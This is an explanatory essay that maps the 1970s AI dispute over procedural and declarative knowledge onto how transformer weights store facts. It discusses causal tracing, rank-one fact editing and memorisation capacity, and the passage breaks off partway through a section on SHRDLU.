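# Is the knowledge in a neural network's weights procedural, declarative or neither?

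## The 1970s dispute over procedural and declarative knowledge

In artificial intelligence (AI), declarative knowledge consists of statements that a separate, general process consults and reasons from. Procedural knowledge is built into the process that uses it, so the system acts on it without stating it anywhere. A navigation program with a map and a general route-finder stores its knowledge of the streets declaratively. A delivery robot whose whole program is "forward ten metres, left, forward thirty" has some of the same knowledge procedurally, because its moves work only if the streets are laid out a certain way, but it contains no statement about streets.

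Philosophers draw a similar line between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Aristotle made roughly this distinction with the words *epistêmê* (scientific knowledge) and *technê* (skill or craft), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. For AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s, the distinction was practical because they had to put human knowledge into machines and disagreed about which form to use.

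Neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, raise the question again. After learning from examples, a network can complete the sentence "The capital of France is" and translate a letter, but nobody wrote the fact or the skill into it as a statement or a procedure. Training produces a very long list of numbers. Those numbers might amount to statements, to procedures, or to something the old terms don't fit. The older dispute provides vocabulary for asking which, and some ways of checking.

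### McCarthy's case for statements

John McCarthy made the first serious proposal for a machine with declarative knowledge in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). The paper described an "advice taker", a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. Some earlier programs, such as Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theory Machine, also manipulated formal sentences. But their heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, were written into the program code. McCarthy wanted to express the heuristics in the formal language too, so that anyone could improve the program's behaviour by telling it things, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside.

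McCarthy's motive was learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the numerical weights it gave to different features of a position, but McCarthy doubted that any existing scheme could discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition in checkers. He thought a machine could find an abstraction only if it had a fairly simple way to represent it, and he rejected "nerve nets", Turing machines and ordinary computer programs for this purpose. They can represent any behaviour, but interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and a small change at the abstract level has no simple counterpart in the representation. He compared this to a genetic code made of blueprints, in which a mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet. Training now routinely finds good networks despite their rarity, but McCarthy's objection about small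 changes still applies when someone tries to alter one fact in a trained network.

A programmer instructs a machine mainly in imperative sentences (do this, then that). People instruct one another mainly in declarative sentences, with a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy listed the advantages of each. For imperatives there were two:

1. The procedure is already laid out, so the machine carries it out faster.
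2. The programmer starts with a machine in a basic state and need not assume that it knows anything.

For declaratives there were four:

1. They can take advantage of what the machine already knows.
2. They have logical consequences, and a designer can arrange for the machine to have the simpler ones at hand.
3. Their meaning depends much less on their order, which makes afterthoughts easier.
4. Their effect depends less on the machine's previous state, so the instructor needs to know less about that state.

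Almost three decades later, McCarthy (1987) still held this view in *Logic in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that facts have meaning apart from their uses, so a machine can use a fact for a purpose that nobody had in mind when the machine acquired it. He considered facts easier to communicate than procedures and noted that they combine by inference to give new facts. He also wrote that "even a how-to-do-it book consists almost entirely of facts".

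### One fact in two forms

Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks about in a small artificial world and discussed them with its user in English. Blocks were therefore the natural example when Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the ways of representing knowledge then in use. Take the fact that "on" carries through a pile. In predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic, it reads:

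$$\forall x,y,z\;\; \big(\mathrm{On}(x,z)\wedge \mathrm{On}(z,y)\big)\supset \mathrm{On}(x,y)$$

For any three objects x, y and z, if x is on z and z is on y, then x is on y, where "on" means anywhere higher in the same pile. This formula contains no instructions. A general theorem-proving program can use it to show that the top block of a tower is on the table. The program can also reason backwards with it to show that if x is on z but not on y, then z is not on y.

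Planner, a programming language of the period, turns the fact into a procedure called a "theorem", which pairs a goal with a list of steps. Here the goal is to establish that X is on Y, and the steps are to establish that X is on some Z and then that Z is on Y. The theorem seems to have the same content as the fact and gives the same answer to a question about the tower, but it works in only one direction. It can't be used to show that z is *not* on y, because it applies only when the goal is to show that one thing is on another.

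Winograd presented it alongside another theorem with the same goal, whose steps are to clear the top of Y, grasp X, move to Y and let go. This theorem is a program for stacking, and running it puts a block in a new place. Another theorem runs whenever the system records that one object is on another, and it erases the record that the lower object has a clear top.

Planner was an attempt to combine some advantages of procedural and declarative representation. A Planner program posts a goal, such as block A being on block B, instead of calling a theorem by name. The system then searches an index for theorems whose goals match that pattern and tries them, backing up when one fails. The programmer can recommend which theorems to try. Planner behaves like an ordinary programming language when the recommendations are specific, and does a general search through all the possibilities when there are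 none.

### Generality against efficiency

Winograd placed logic and programs at "two opposite poles". A theorem prover works with any subject, and each fact in it is valid whatever else the system contains, so adding a fact is easy. But the prover is slow, because at each step it may try any fact that fits by the rules of logic, with no way to tell which ones are likely to matter. Winograd estimated that each doubling of the number of facts roughly squared the running time. Such systems had handled only tiny collections, usually under a hundred facts and often under ten.

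Programs run fast because the programmer has already decided what they do at each step, and they stay fast as they grow if they are well structured. But they can do only what somebody planned for. A change to one subroutine can also disrupt every other routine that relies on it, so anyone adding knowledge to a program has to consider how the addition affects the rest.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), experience with slow theorem provers pushed researchers towards the procedural side. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, wrote that uniform search and logical techniques had proved "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems, and that intelligence rests on using a great deal of varied knowledge in procedural ways. Their example was the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather". If "funny nose" replaces "feather",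 even a five-year-old reads the sentence differently, because feathers are good for tickling and noses are not. Goldstein and Papert imagined a small procedure attached to the word "tickle" that searches for a tickler, a victim and an instrument, and rejects noses as instruments. The procedure makes the knowledge about feathers available when it is needed to interpret the sentence, and also ties that knowledge to tickling.

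Winograd returned to the dispute in a 1975 chapter, "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy". The blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012) quotes several of its arguments for procedures. Winograd argued that the most natural way to get a robot to build stacks is to write a program that builds them, and that the same is true of playing games and proving geometry theorems. He also argued that procedures make it easy to include heuristic knowledge. Second-order knowledge, meaning knowledge about the system's own knowledge, can in theory be stated declaratively, but Winograd found this "extremely difficult" outside the context of a particular reasoning process.

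The second half of the chapter tries to join the procedural and declarative approaches with frames, according to a 1976 review of *Representation and Understanding*, the collection in which it appeared. A frame gathers the facts and procedures that belong to one concept. In Winograd's lectures, the frame for "pay" is a special case of the frame for "give" in which the object is money and the reason is a debt. Whatever is true of giving is then also true of paying, and a procedure attached to the "pay" frame can check whether an act counts as a payment.

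The philosopher Jason Stanley argued in the 2011 book *Know How* that the two sides disagreed only about ways of computing the same knowledge, not about kinds of knowledge. A program can store the general statement that all humans are mortal and infer from it that a particular person is mortal, or it can use a procedure that records "mortal" whenever somebody adds a human to the database. Both methods produce the same true record. The blog post objects that a procedure's output may be a performance, which is neither true nor false. Winograd's block theorems include support for both positions. Planner's theorem about piles reaches the same conclusion as the logical formula, as Stanley would expect, but the stacking theorem produces a stack of blocks rather than a conclusion.

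### Where the knowledge sits

Nilsson (1987) drew the distinction more sharply in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*. The paper describes a machine whose memory holds a set of sentences, $\Delta$. Given the memory and the current input, a function *act* picks an action and a function *mem* updates the memory, which includes drawing inferences. At one end of a spectrum, *act* and *mem* are highly specialised for the machine's task and surroundings, and its knowledge is largely procedural. The knowledge is largely declarative at the other end, where both functions are general-purpose and everything specific to the application is in $\Delta$.

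Nilsson's example is a robot that paints boxes green. Its *act* contains a rule that if $\Delta$ includes the sentence Box(η) for some object η, the robot paints that object green. Suppose $\Delta$ includes the sentences "everything blue is a box" and "G17 is blue", but not Box(G17). The rule responds to strings of symbols, so it does not fire until *mem* has derived Box(G17) from the other two sentences. The robot therefore holds the knowledge that blue things are boxes declaratively, and one could use that sentence for sorting or counting as well as for painting. The knowledge that boxes should be green exists only as a rule in *act*, because no sentence in $\Delta$ states it.

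Nilsson favoured the declarative end but did not know how far one could go in that direction at a reasonable speed. There is also a limit unrelated to speed. If we move the rule out of *act* and write it into $\Delta$ as the sentence "paint every box green", the robot needs another rule for obeying sentences of that sort. If we write that rule into $\Delta$ as well, the robot needs yet another.

Lewis Carroll told a version of this in the 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts the premises of a short argument in geometry but not the conclusion. Achilles proposes a further premise, that if the others are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, and still does not draw the conclusion. Adding more premises never helps, because the Tortoise has to make the inference, and a premise cannot do that for him. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle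 used the same kind of regress against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first. People can consult a rule well or badly, so doing it intelligently would require consulting another rule first, and so on without end. Rapaport (2001), in *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy*, lists Ryle's essay "Knowing How and Knowing That" first, although it was not part of the AI dispute.

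AI researchers ran into the regress when building programs. Barr and Davidson (1980), in *Representation of Knowledge*, compared a data structure to an encyclopedia, which without a reader is just ink on paper. McCarthy, who wanted a program to hold all its information declaratively, conceded in 1987 that it must hold some of it procedurally, since otherwise "there wouldn't be a program to do anything". Statements do nothing without a program to use them, though a program can run without containing any statements. No system is therefore purely declarative, and finding something procedural in a neural network would prove little about it. One can still ask how much of the network's knowledge works as statements, and how general the process is that reads them.

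### What a neural network stores

A neural network consists of many simple units, each holding a number called its activation. Connections join the units, and each connection has a strength called its weight. An input sets some of the activations, and the network computes the rest from these and the weights. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

In 1986 McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, gave an example small enough to check by hand. Four units stand for what something looks like and four others for what it smells like. Each of the four sight units connects to each of the four smell units, which makes sixteen weights. The activation of a smell unit is the sum of the sight activations, each multiplied by the weight on its connection:

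$$b_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j$$

The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). The sight of a grilled steak is (−1, +1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, +1, +1, −1). To make the sight of the rose produce its smell, set each weight to a quarter of the product of the activations at its two ends. Do the same for the steak. With a row for each smell unit and a column for each sight unit, this gives two matrices, in which the quarter in front multiplies every entry:

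$$W_{\text{rose}}=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1&+1&-1\\-1&+1&+1&-1\\+1&-1&-1&+1\\+1&-1&-1&+1\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_{\text{steak}}=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1&+1&-1\\-1&+1&-1&+1\\-1&+1&-1&+1\\+1&-1&+1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now add them, entry by entry:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&+.5&-.5\\-.5&+.5&0&0\\0&0&-.5&+.5\\+.5&-.5&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This one matrix produces the correct smell for both the rose and the steak. When the input is the sight of the rose, the top smell unit gets (.5 × −1) + (−.5 × 1) = −1, which is correct, and the other three units are also correct. The associations do not interfere because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated, meaning that the products of their corresponding values add up to zero.

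A network that starts with every weight at zero can learn these weights by experiencing sight and smell together, if each connection changes a little each time in proportion to the product of the activations of the two units it connects. This is a form of the Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. On its own, the rule works only for uncorrelated patterns, but McClelland and colleagues noted that better learning rules remove this restriction.

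No weight in $W$ stores how roses smell separately from how steak smells. Half of the weights are zero because the contributions from the two associations cancelled. In the other half the contributions were equal, so every nonzero weight affects the response to both the rose and the steak. For example, changing the −.5 at the start of the second row to zero makes the second smell unit respond at half strength to both. The two associations are still separable, because subtracting $W_{\text{rose}}$ from $W$ leaves exactly $W_{\text{steak}}$. Somebody who knew the right pattern could therefore remove the rose association without changing the steak one. McClelland and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that using knowledge in such a system is part of the processing itself.

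The language models behind chatbots are transformers, a far larger kind of network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of activations, often thousands of them. These lists pass through many layers, mostly of two types. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and brings in a mixture of information from them, so that in "The capital of France is" the final position can receive information from "France". A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (for multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the activations there by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and multiplies by another matrix. Each of these multiplications is the rose-and-steak operation at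 a much larger scale. At the end, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training consists mostly of making small adjustments to all the weights, over a huge amount of text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

Nilsson's criterion does not clearly classify such a machine. The machine's arithmetic is general-purpose, since it only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function. Everything the model has learned about France is in the weights, so the weights look like $\Delta$ and the knowledge looks declarative. But $\Delta$ was a set of sentences, and no one has written sentences in the weights. One can just as well count the weights as part of *act*, a function that training has highly specialised, and then the knowledge looks procedural. To apply the criterion, one must first decide which part of the system stores the knowledge and which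 part reads it. In the 1970s the designer made that decision, but a trained network has no designer who has made it.

### Four tests

It is more useful to ask what benefits advocates of declarative knowledge expected from storing knowledge as statements. A researcher can look for those benefits in a network without first deciding what counts as the store.

The idea of separate storage comes from Nilsson's picture, in which the facts are in one place and the general machinery for using them is in another. For a network, the question is whether the weights that matter for facts differ from those that matter for skills such as grammar or arithmetic. Given the regress, some machinery is to be expected in any system, so a clean division would favour the declarative reading and a thorough mixture would count against it.

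McCarthy's favourite advantage of declarative knowledge was that knowledge acquired for one purpose could be reused for others that nobody foresaw. Nilsson mentions a case where reuse failed, INTERNIST, a program that helped physicians with diagnosis. Its medical knowledge was in data structures that nobody could easily read as sentences, and Lenat and Feigenbaum complained that the knowledge "isn't stored in the right way" for connecting the program to one that learns. A neural network's knowledge is reusable to the extent that the network can learn a fact in one wording or task and produce it correctly in others.

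Barr and Davidson used "modularity" for the ability to add, modify or delete one piece of knowledge with clearly limited effects on the rest. Modifiability, as a test for networks, is slightly stricter, because the consequences of the change should also follow while everything unrelated stays the same. Storing knowledge as sentences does not guarantee this. If Nilsson's robot has already derived that G17 is a box, and someone deletes the sentence that G17 is blue, the derived sentence stays in memory and the robot goes on painting, unless it also recorded where the derived sentence came from. A network that keeps some old consequences after a change therefore does no worse than a database that keeps no such records.

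Inspectability is how far an outsider can find and read a piece of knowledge in a system. Of the tests, it bears most directly on oversight, since some expert systems could show a user the rules behind their conclusions. Nilsson pointed out that the names in a stored sentence help only the people who read it. The machine would work just as well with "all G011 are G023" as with "all boxes are green", but a person reading the first version would need to know what G011 refers to, and the sentence doesn't contain that information. A network has no such names, so an outsider has to discover both which pattern of numbers carries a piece of knowledge and what that pattern stands for.

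## The case that weights store facts

If a database contains the record (Dante, born-in, Florence), a program can send it the query (Dante, born-in, X) and receive "Florence". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether language models could answer such queries without being trained for the test. They rewrote each query as a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing the fact if it could fill the gap correctly.

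The largest set of questions covered about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. The best model was BERT-large, a transformer with 340 million weights that had learned by filling in hidden words. It ranked the right word first, out of about 21,000 candidates, in 32.3% of cases. Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. The researchers also built a database in the conventional way, with a program that extracts facts from text. This program scored 33.8%, though they gave it the sentences that expressed the facts and generous help in matching names. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT-large reached 74.5%.

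Newer models recall far more facts than earlier ones did. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by a Chinese university's Linux club. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

Correct answers do not show how a system produces them. Winograd's logical formula and his Planner theorem both answer the question about the tower of blocks, and Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which words tend to occur together. Stronger evidence that the weights store facts comes from looking inside the network.

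### Keys and values

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a memory. Leaving out some constant terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one position in the text, $K$ and $V$ are the layer's two weight matrices, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $i$ of $K$ is a "key", $k_i$, and row $i$ of $V$ is the matching "value", $v_i$. Each pair belongs to one unit of the layer, called a neuron. The layer multiplies $x$ by each key to measure how well they match, scales each value by the strength of its match, and adds up the results.

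Take a layer with three neurons and the input $x=(2,-1,1)$:

| Neuron | Key | Match with $x$ | After $f$ | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 6, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (4, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

The contributions add up to (1, 5, 0). A transformer adds a layer's output to its input, so the activations become (3, 4, 1). Suppose this is the last layer, and the first two numbers are the model's scores for "London" and "Paris". London led by 2 to −1 before the layer, and Paris leads by 4 to 3 after it. On the key-value account, the first key has detected something like "the capital of France is", and its value has written "Paris".

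Geva and colleagues tested the account on a 16-layer transformer with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten random neurons per layer, found the 25 training passages that most strongly matched each neuron's key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows. The researchers then checked whether each value's highest-scoring word was the word that came next in its key's best-matching passage. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers. The rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is still low but thousands of times higher than chance (0.0004%).

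These results support the idea that the layer pairs pattern detectors with outputs, but "about television shows" is a topic, not a fact. Also, a single neuron usually doesn't decide the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. If the layer stores facts, it must spread them over many neurons, as the rose-and-steak matrix spreads two associations over sixteen weights.

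### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, and with 1,000 facts that it completed correctly. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives some probability to "Seattle". The researchers record all the activations.
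2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the activations for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one position and one layer they put back the activations from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues as usual.

They repeat the third run for every position and every layer. The indirect effect of each location is the probability that restoring it brings back:

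$$\text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring activations at the end of the sentence in the last layers brought the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The only other effective location was the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the middle layers, where restoring the activations at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 lost percentage points.

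Two further experiments pointed to the feed-forward layers. In the first, restoring only what these layers had contributed at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for the attention layers. The researchers had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once to get this effect, because restoring a single layer's contribution did almost nothing. In the second, they restored the subject in a low layer while holding the later feed-forward layers at their corrupted values. The restoration then lost its effect, so a clean subject helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it.

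Meng and colleagues concluded that a middle feed-forward layer receives a pattern identifying a subject and outputs stored properties of that subject, which attention then copies to the end of the sentence. The decisive token can come before the last token of the subject. For "Windows Media Player", the model seems to retrieve the manufacturer at "Windows".

### Writing a fact into the weights

Tracing intervenes on activations, whereas the claim is about weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to write a new fact into the weights of one feed-forward layer. They treated the layer's second matrix as an associative memory of the rose-and-steak kind. Their "key" is the whole pattern of neuron activity that reaches this matrix, not the detector of one neuron. The edit is

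$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $W$ is the existing matrix and $\hat W$ the edited one. $W$ is the matrix $V$ from the key-value formula with rows and columns exchanged, because Meng and colleagues write patterns as columns.
- $k_*$ is the key for the subject, for example the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of "Space Needle".
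- $v_*$ is the output that the layer should now give for that key.
- $Wk_*$ is what the layer gives at present, so $v_*-Wk_*$ is the correction needed.
- $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, $C^{-1}$, turns the edit away from patterns that other keys use heavily.
- $\Lambda$ is the correction, scaled to the right size.

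Multiplying the edited matrix $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$, as required. Of all the matrices that satisfy this requirement, $\hat W$ disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by squared error.

The rose and the steak show how the equation works. Suppose we want the sight of the rose, $k_*=(1,-1,-1,1)$, to produce the smell of steak, $v_*=(-1,1,1,-1)$. The matrix $W$ currently gives the smell of the rose, $(-1,-1,1,1)$, so the correction is $(0,2,0,-2)$. The two sight patterns are uncorrelated, so $C^{-1}$ only divides the key by four:

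$$\hat W=W+\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\\0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&.5&-.5\\0&0&-.5&.5\\0&0&-.5&.5\\0&0&.5&-.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit subtracts $W_{\text{rose}}$ and adds a new matrix linking the sight of the rose to the smell of steak. Both matrices are rank-one, meaning that each is a single column times a single row. The sight of the rose now produces the smell of steak, and the sight of the steak still does too. The edit changes eight weights together, in the right proportions, whereas changing one weight by hand damaged both associations.

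In a language model, $k_*$ and $v_*$ have to be found. To get $k_*$, Meng and colleagues put the subject after each of 50 short random texts and averaged the resulting patterns. To get $v_*$, they searched for an output that made the model complete the sentence with the new object but changed its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The key therefore identifies only the subject, and the value carries both the relation and the object.

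They tested the method on false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new object to the true one in 100.0% of the original sentences and 96.4% of rephrasings. On similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After ordinary further training of one layer instead, it did so only 40.4% of the time. The edited model also wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which fits the new profession but was not part of the edit. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before.

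*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use the rank-one form of an edit like this to find the edited layer, and how to identify the edited relation from the changed weights.

The experiment shows that changing one layer is enough to change a fact, but not that the model originally stored the fact there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that edits can succeed in layers other than the ones tracing identifies. Edits also fail to carry over to some of a fact's consequences, such as the same fact stated in reverse.

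Garcia and colleagues at Stanford went further by building the memory from scratch. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, compute the weights of a feed-forward layer directly from a list of facts, without training the layer. They begin with the plain associative memory

$$W=\sum_j v_{f(j)}\,k_j^{\top}$$

in which $v_{f(j)}$ is the value that belongs with key $k_j$. This is the rose-and-steak recipe again, except for the factor of a quarter. The actual layer first transforms the keys in a non-linear way, so that it can hold many more of them. In a small transformer, attention had to pick one key out of a string of irrelevant tokens and pass it to the layer. Attention does this imperfectly, so the layer was usable only if the right value beat its rivals by a clear margin. The researchers could then change the facts by removing the layer and inserting another. This worked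 almost perfectly, while earlier editing methods fell to scores as low as about 30% when they had to change a tenth of the facts.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that one can rewrite any feed-forward layer of this type as a Hebbian memory, under a mild technical condition. The theorem applies equally to a layer that has learned to add numbers and one that has learned capitals, so it cannot show that the layers of real models contain facts. The swapped layer is better evidence because it shows that a transformer can use a table of facts that someone else has written, though the researchers showed this only in a small model on an artificial task.

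### From subject to answer

A memory that stores facts also needs a way to retrieve the right one. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, get from prompt to answer. They gave each model about 1,200 incomplete sentences, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Their main method was to block attention between chosen positions over several neighbouring layers and measure how much the probability of the answer fell.

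Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early layers add information about it. Researchers converted the activations there into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark", "Tony" and "armor". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia's text about it. Switching off the early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off the attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

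Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Blocking this step reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. Attention in later layers then moves information from the enriched subject there too, and blocking that step reduced the probability by up to 60%.

Attention does more at this point than copy the subject's strongest association. At the subject's position, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among all the words in the model's vocabulary, but in 68.2% of sentences at least one attention layer moved it to first place. The process resembles fetching a record for Beats Music and then reading its "owner" field. Such a record is similar to one of Winograd's frames, which gathered what a system knew about one concept.

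The process is less orderly than this suggests. The experiments in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) indicate that some information about the subject has already reached the words of the relation before the final position draws on them. Some of the associations are also in the attention layers. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, and 39.3% for GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) already linked the subject to that answer.

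### Capacity in bits

If weights store facts, there should be a limit to how many they can hold. Researchers measure this limit in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how much information a model needed to reproduce them. A birth date with 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and all of one person's details, excluding the name, carry about 47.6 bits. They trained transformers with between 1 million and 500 million weights and counted only the information in the facts, not the wording. The limit was about 2 bits per weight, whatever the model's depth or width. At that rate,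 a model with 100 million weights can hold 200 million bits, enough for the details of about 4.2 million people.

To reach this limit, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 repetitions, the models stored about 1 bit per weight. After some extra training, they could also give the facts in a new form, as answers to direct questions. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training lost almost nothing, so at the limit the facts took up about a quarter of the space in the rounded weights.

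Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, by measuring something different. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. The total amount a model memorised rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at a level proportional to the number of weights. Models trained on ordinary text also memorised up to their capacity, then began to replace details of individual passages with general patterns.

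Neither figure is universal. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, reached 3.60 bits with the same kind of random data, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 in another family of transformers. The two main estimates also measure different things. A model that can recite a random string has memorised it word for word, but the string has no meaningful content to ask about, so the 2-bit figure is the better guide to factual knowledge.

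Li uses the limit to compare facts with skills. General principles can't be used to work out when an obscure contest began, so a model that knows the date must use some of its capacity to store it. A skill such as following instructions can take up less capacity as training methods improve. Across 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, scores on questions about increasingly obscure facts rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small recent models match much larger older ones on reasoning tests.

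This is good evidence that facts take up room in the weights, but it does not show what form the facts take. A procedural program with a separate line of code for each fact would also grow with the number of facts.

### The store and its reader

The swapped layer comes closest to Nilsson's separate memory, $\Delta$, because the facts change while the rest of the network stays the same. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, it is harder to separate the store from the process that reads it. The layer multiplies its input by the whole matrix, with no separate process to pick out the relevant pair, and the numbers that hold the association also retrieve it. The layer uses those same numbers for whatever else it does, such as responding to a passage that ends in "substitutes".

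The value in an edit is not a statement either, because its meaning depends on the layers that come after it. Meng and colleagues found $v_*$ by searching for an output that would lead the rest of the model to the new answer. Any process that follows the rules of logic can use a sentence in Nilsson's memory, for many purposes, but an association in the weights has a fixed direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both takes two edits. Winograd's Planner theorem about piles had the same limitation.

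Attention layers can also store facts, though the feed-forward layers are usually thought to hold them. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every feed-forward layer, their models still stored close to 2 bits per weight after enough training. Peng and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers in their models held most of the memorised material but that the attention layers provided access to it, so training the attention layers on a new task could destroy the old memories.

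Some systems have a separate store of knowledge. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) distinguishes methods that build large tables of keys and values into a model's layers from methods such as REALM and RETRO, which keep the knowledge outside the model. Designers can edit or extend this outside knowledge without retraining the network. When it consists of documents, it is a store in Nilsson's sense, made of sentences that people can read and correct. The network that reads the documents still has whatever its own weights hold.

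## The case that weights hold know-how

Most models of memory in the 1980s stored copies of patterns in long-term memory, and remembering meant finding a copy and bringing it into working memory. McClelland and colleagues built networks that store only connection strengths, which re-create a pattern when the right input arrives. They concluded that using knowledge no longer means finding it and then applying it, because it is "part and parcel of the processing itself".

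If weights hold know-how, their knowledge would be procedural in the sense used in the 1970s. A feed-forward layer may behave like a key-value memory, which can be taken as evidence for stored facts, but on this view "memory" only describes how the layer responds to its input.

### Acting as though it knew the rules

One example in the 1986 chapter is a model of reading, with units for letters and units for words. The researchers gave it the non-word YEAD with the second letter partly covered, so that it could be either an E or an F. The model settled on E, as a program with spelling rules might, although it has no such rules. The word YEAR matches Y, E and A, and the words BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ match E, A and D. The units for these words become slightly active and send activation back to the letter E, while no word supports F.

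Researchers who built learning programs at the time mostly wanted them to formulate explicit rules. McClelland and colleagues instead wanted learning to find connection strengths that let a network act "as though it knew the rules". As evidence for their approach, they noted that people also follow spelling rules only approximately, and that their model predicts some of the departures.

The proceduralists at MIT had also built knowledge into the process, but they wrote that process themselves. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, gives SHRDLU's procedure for clearing off an object X:

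1. Check whether X supports some object Y.
2. If it does, get rid of Y and return to step 1.
3. If it does not, record that X has a clear top.

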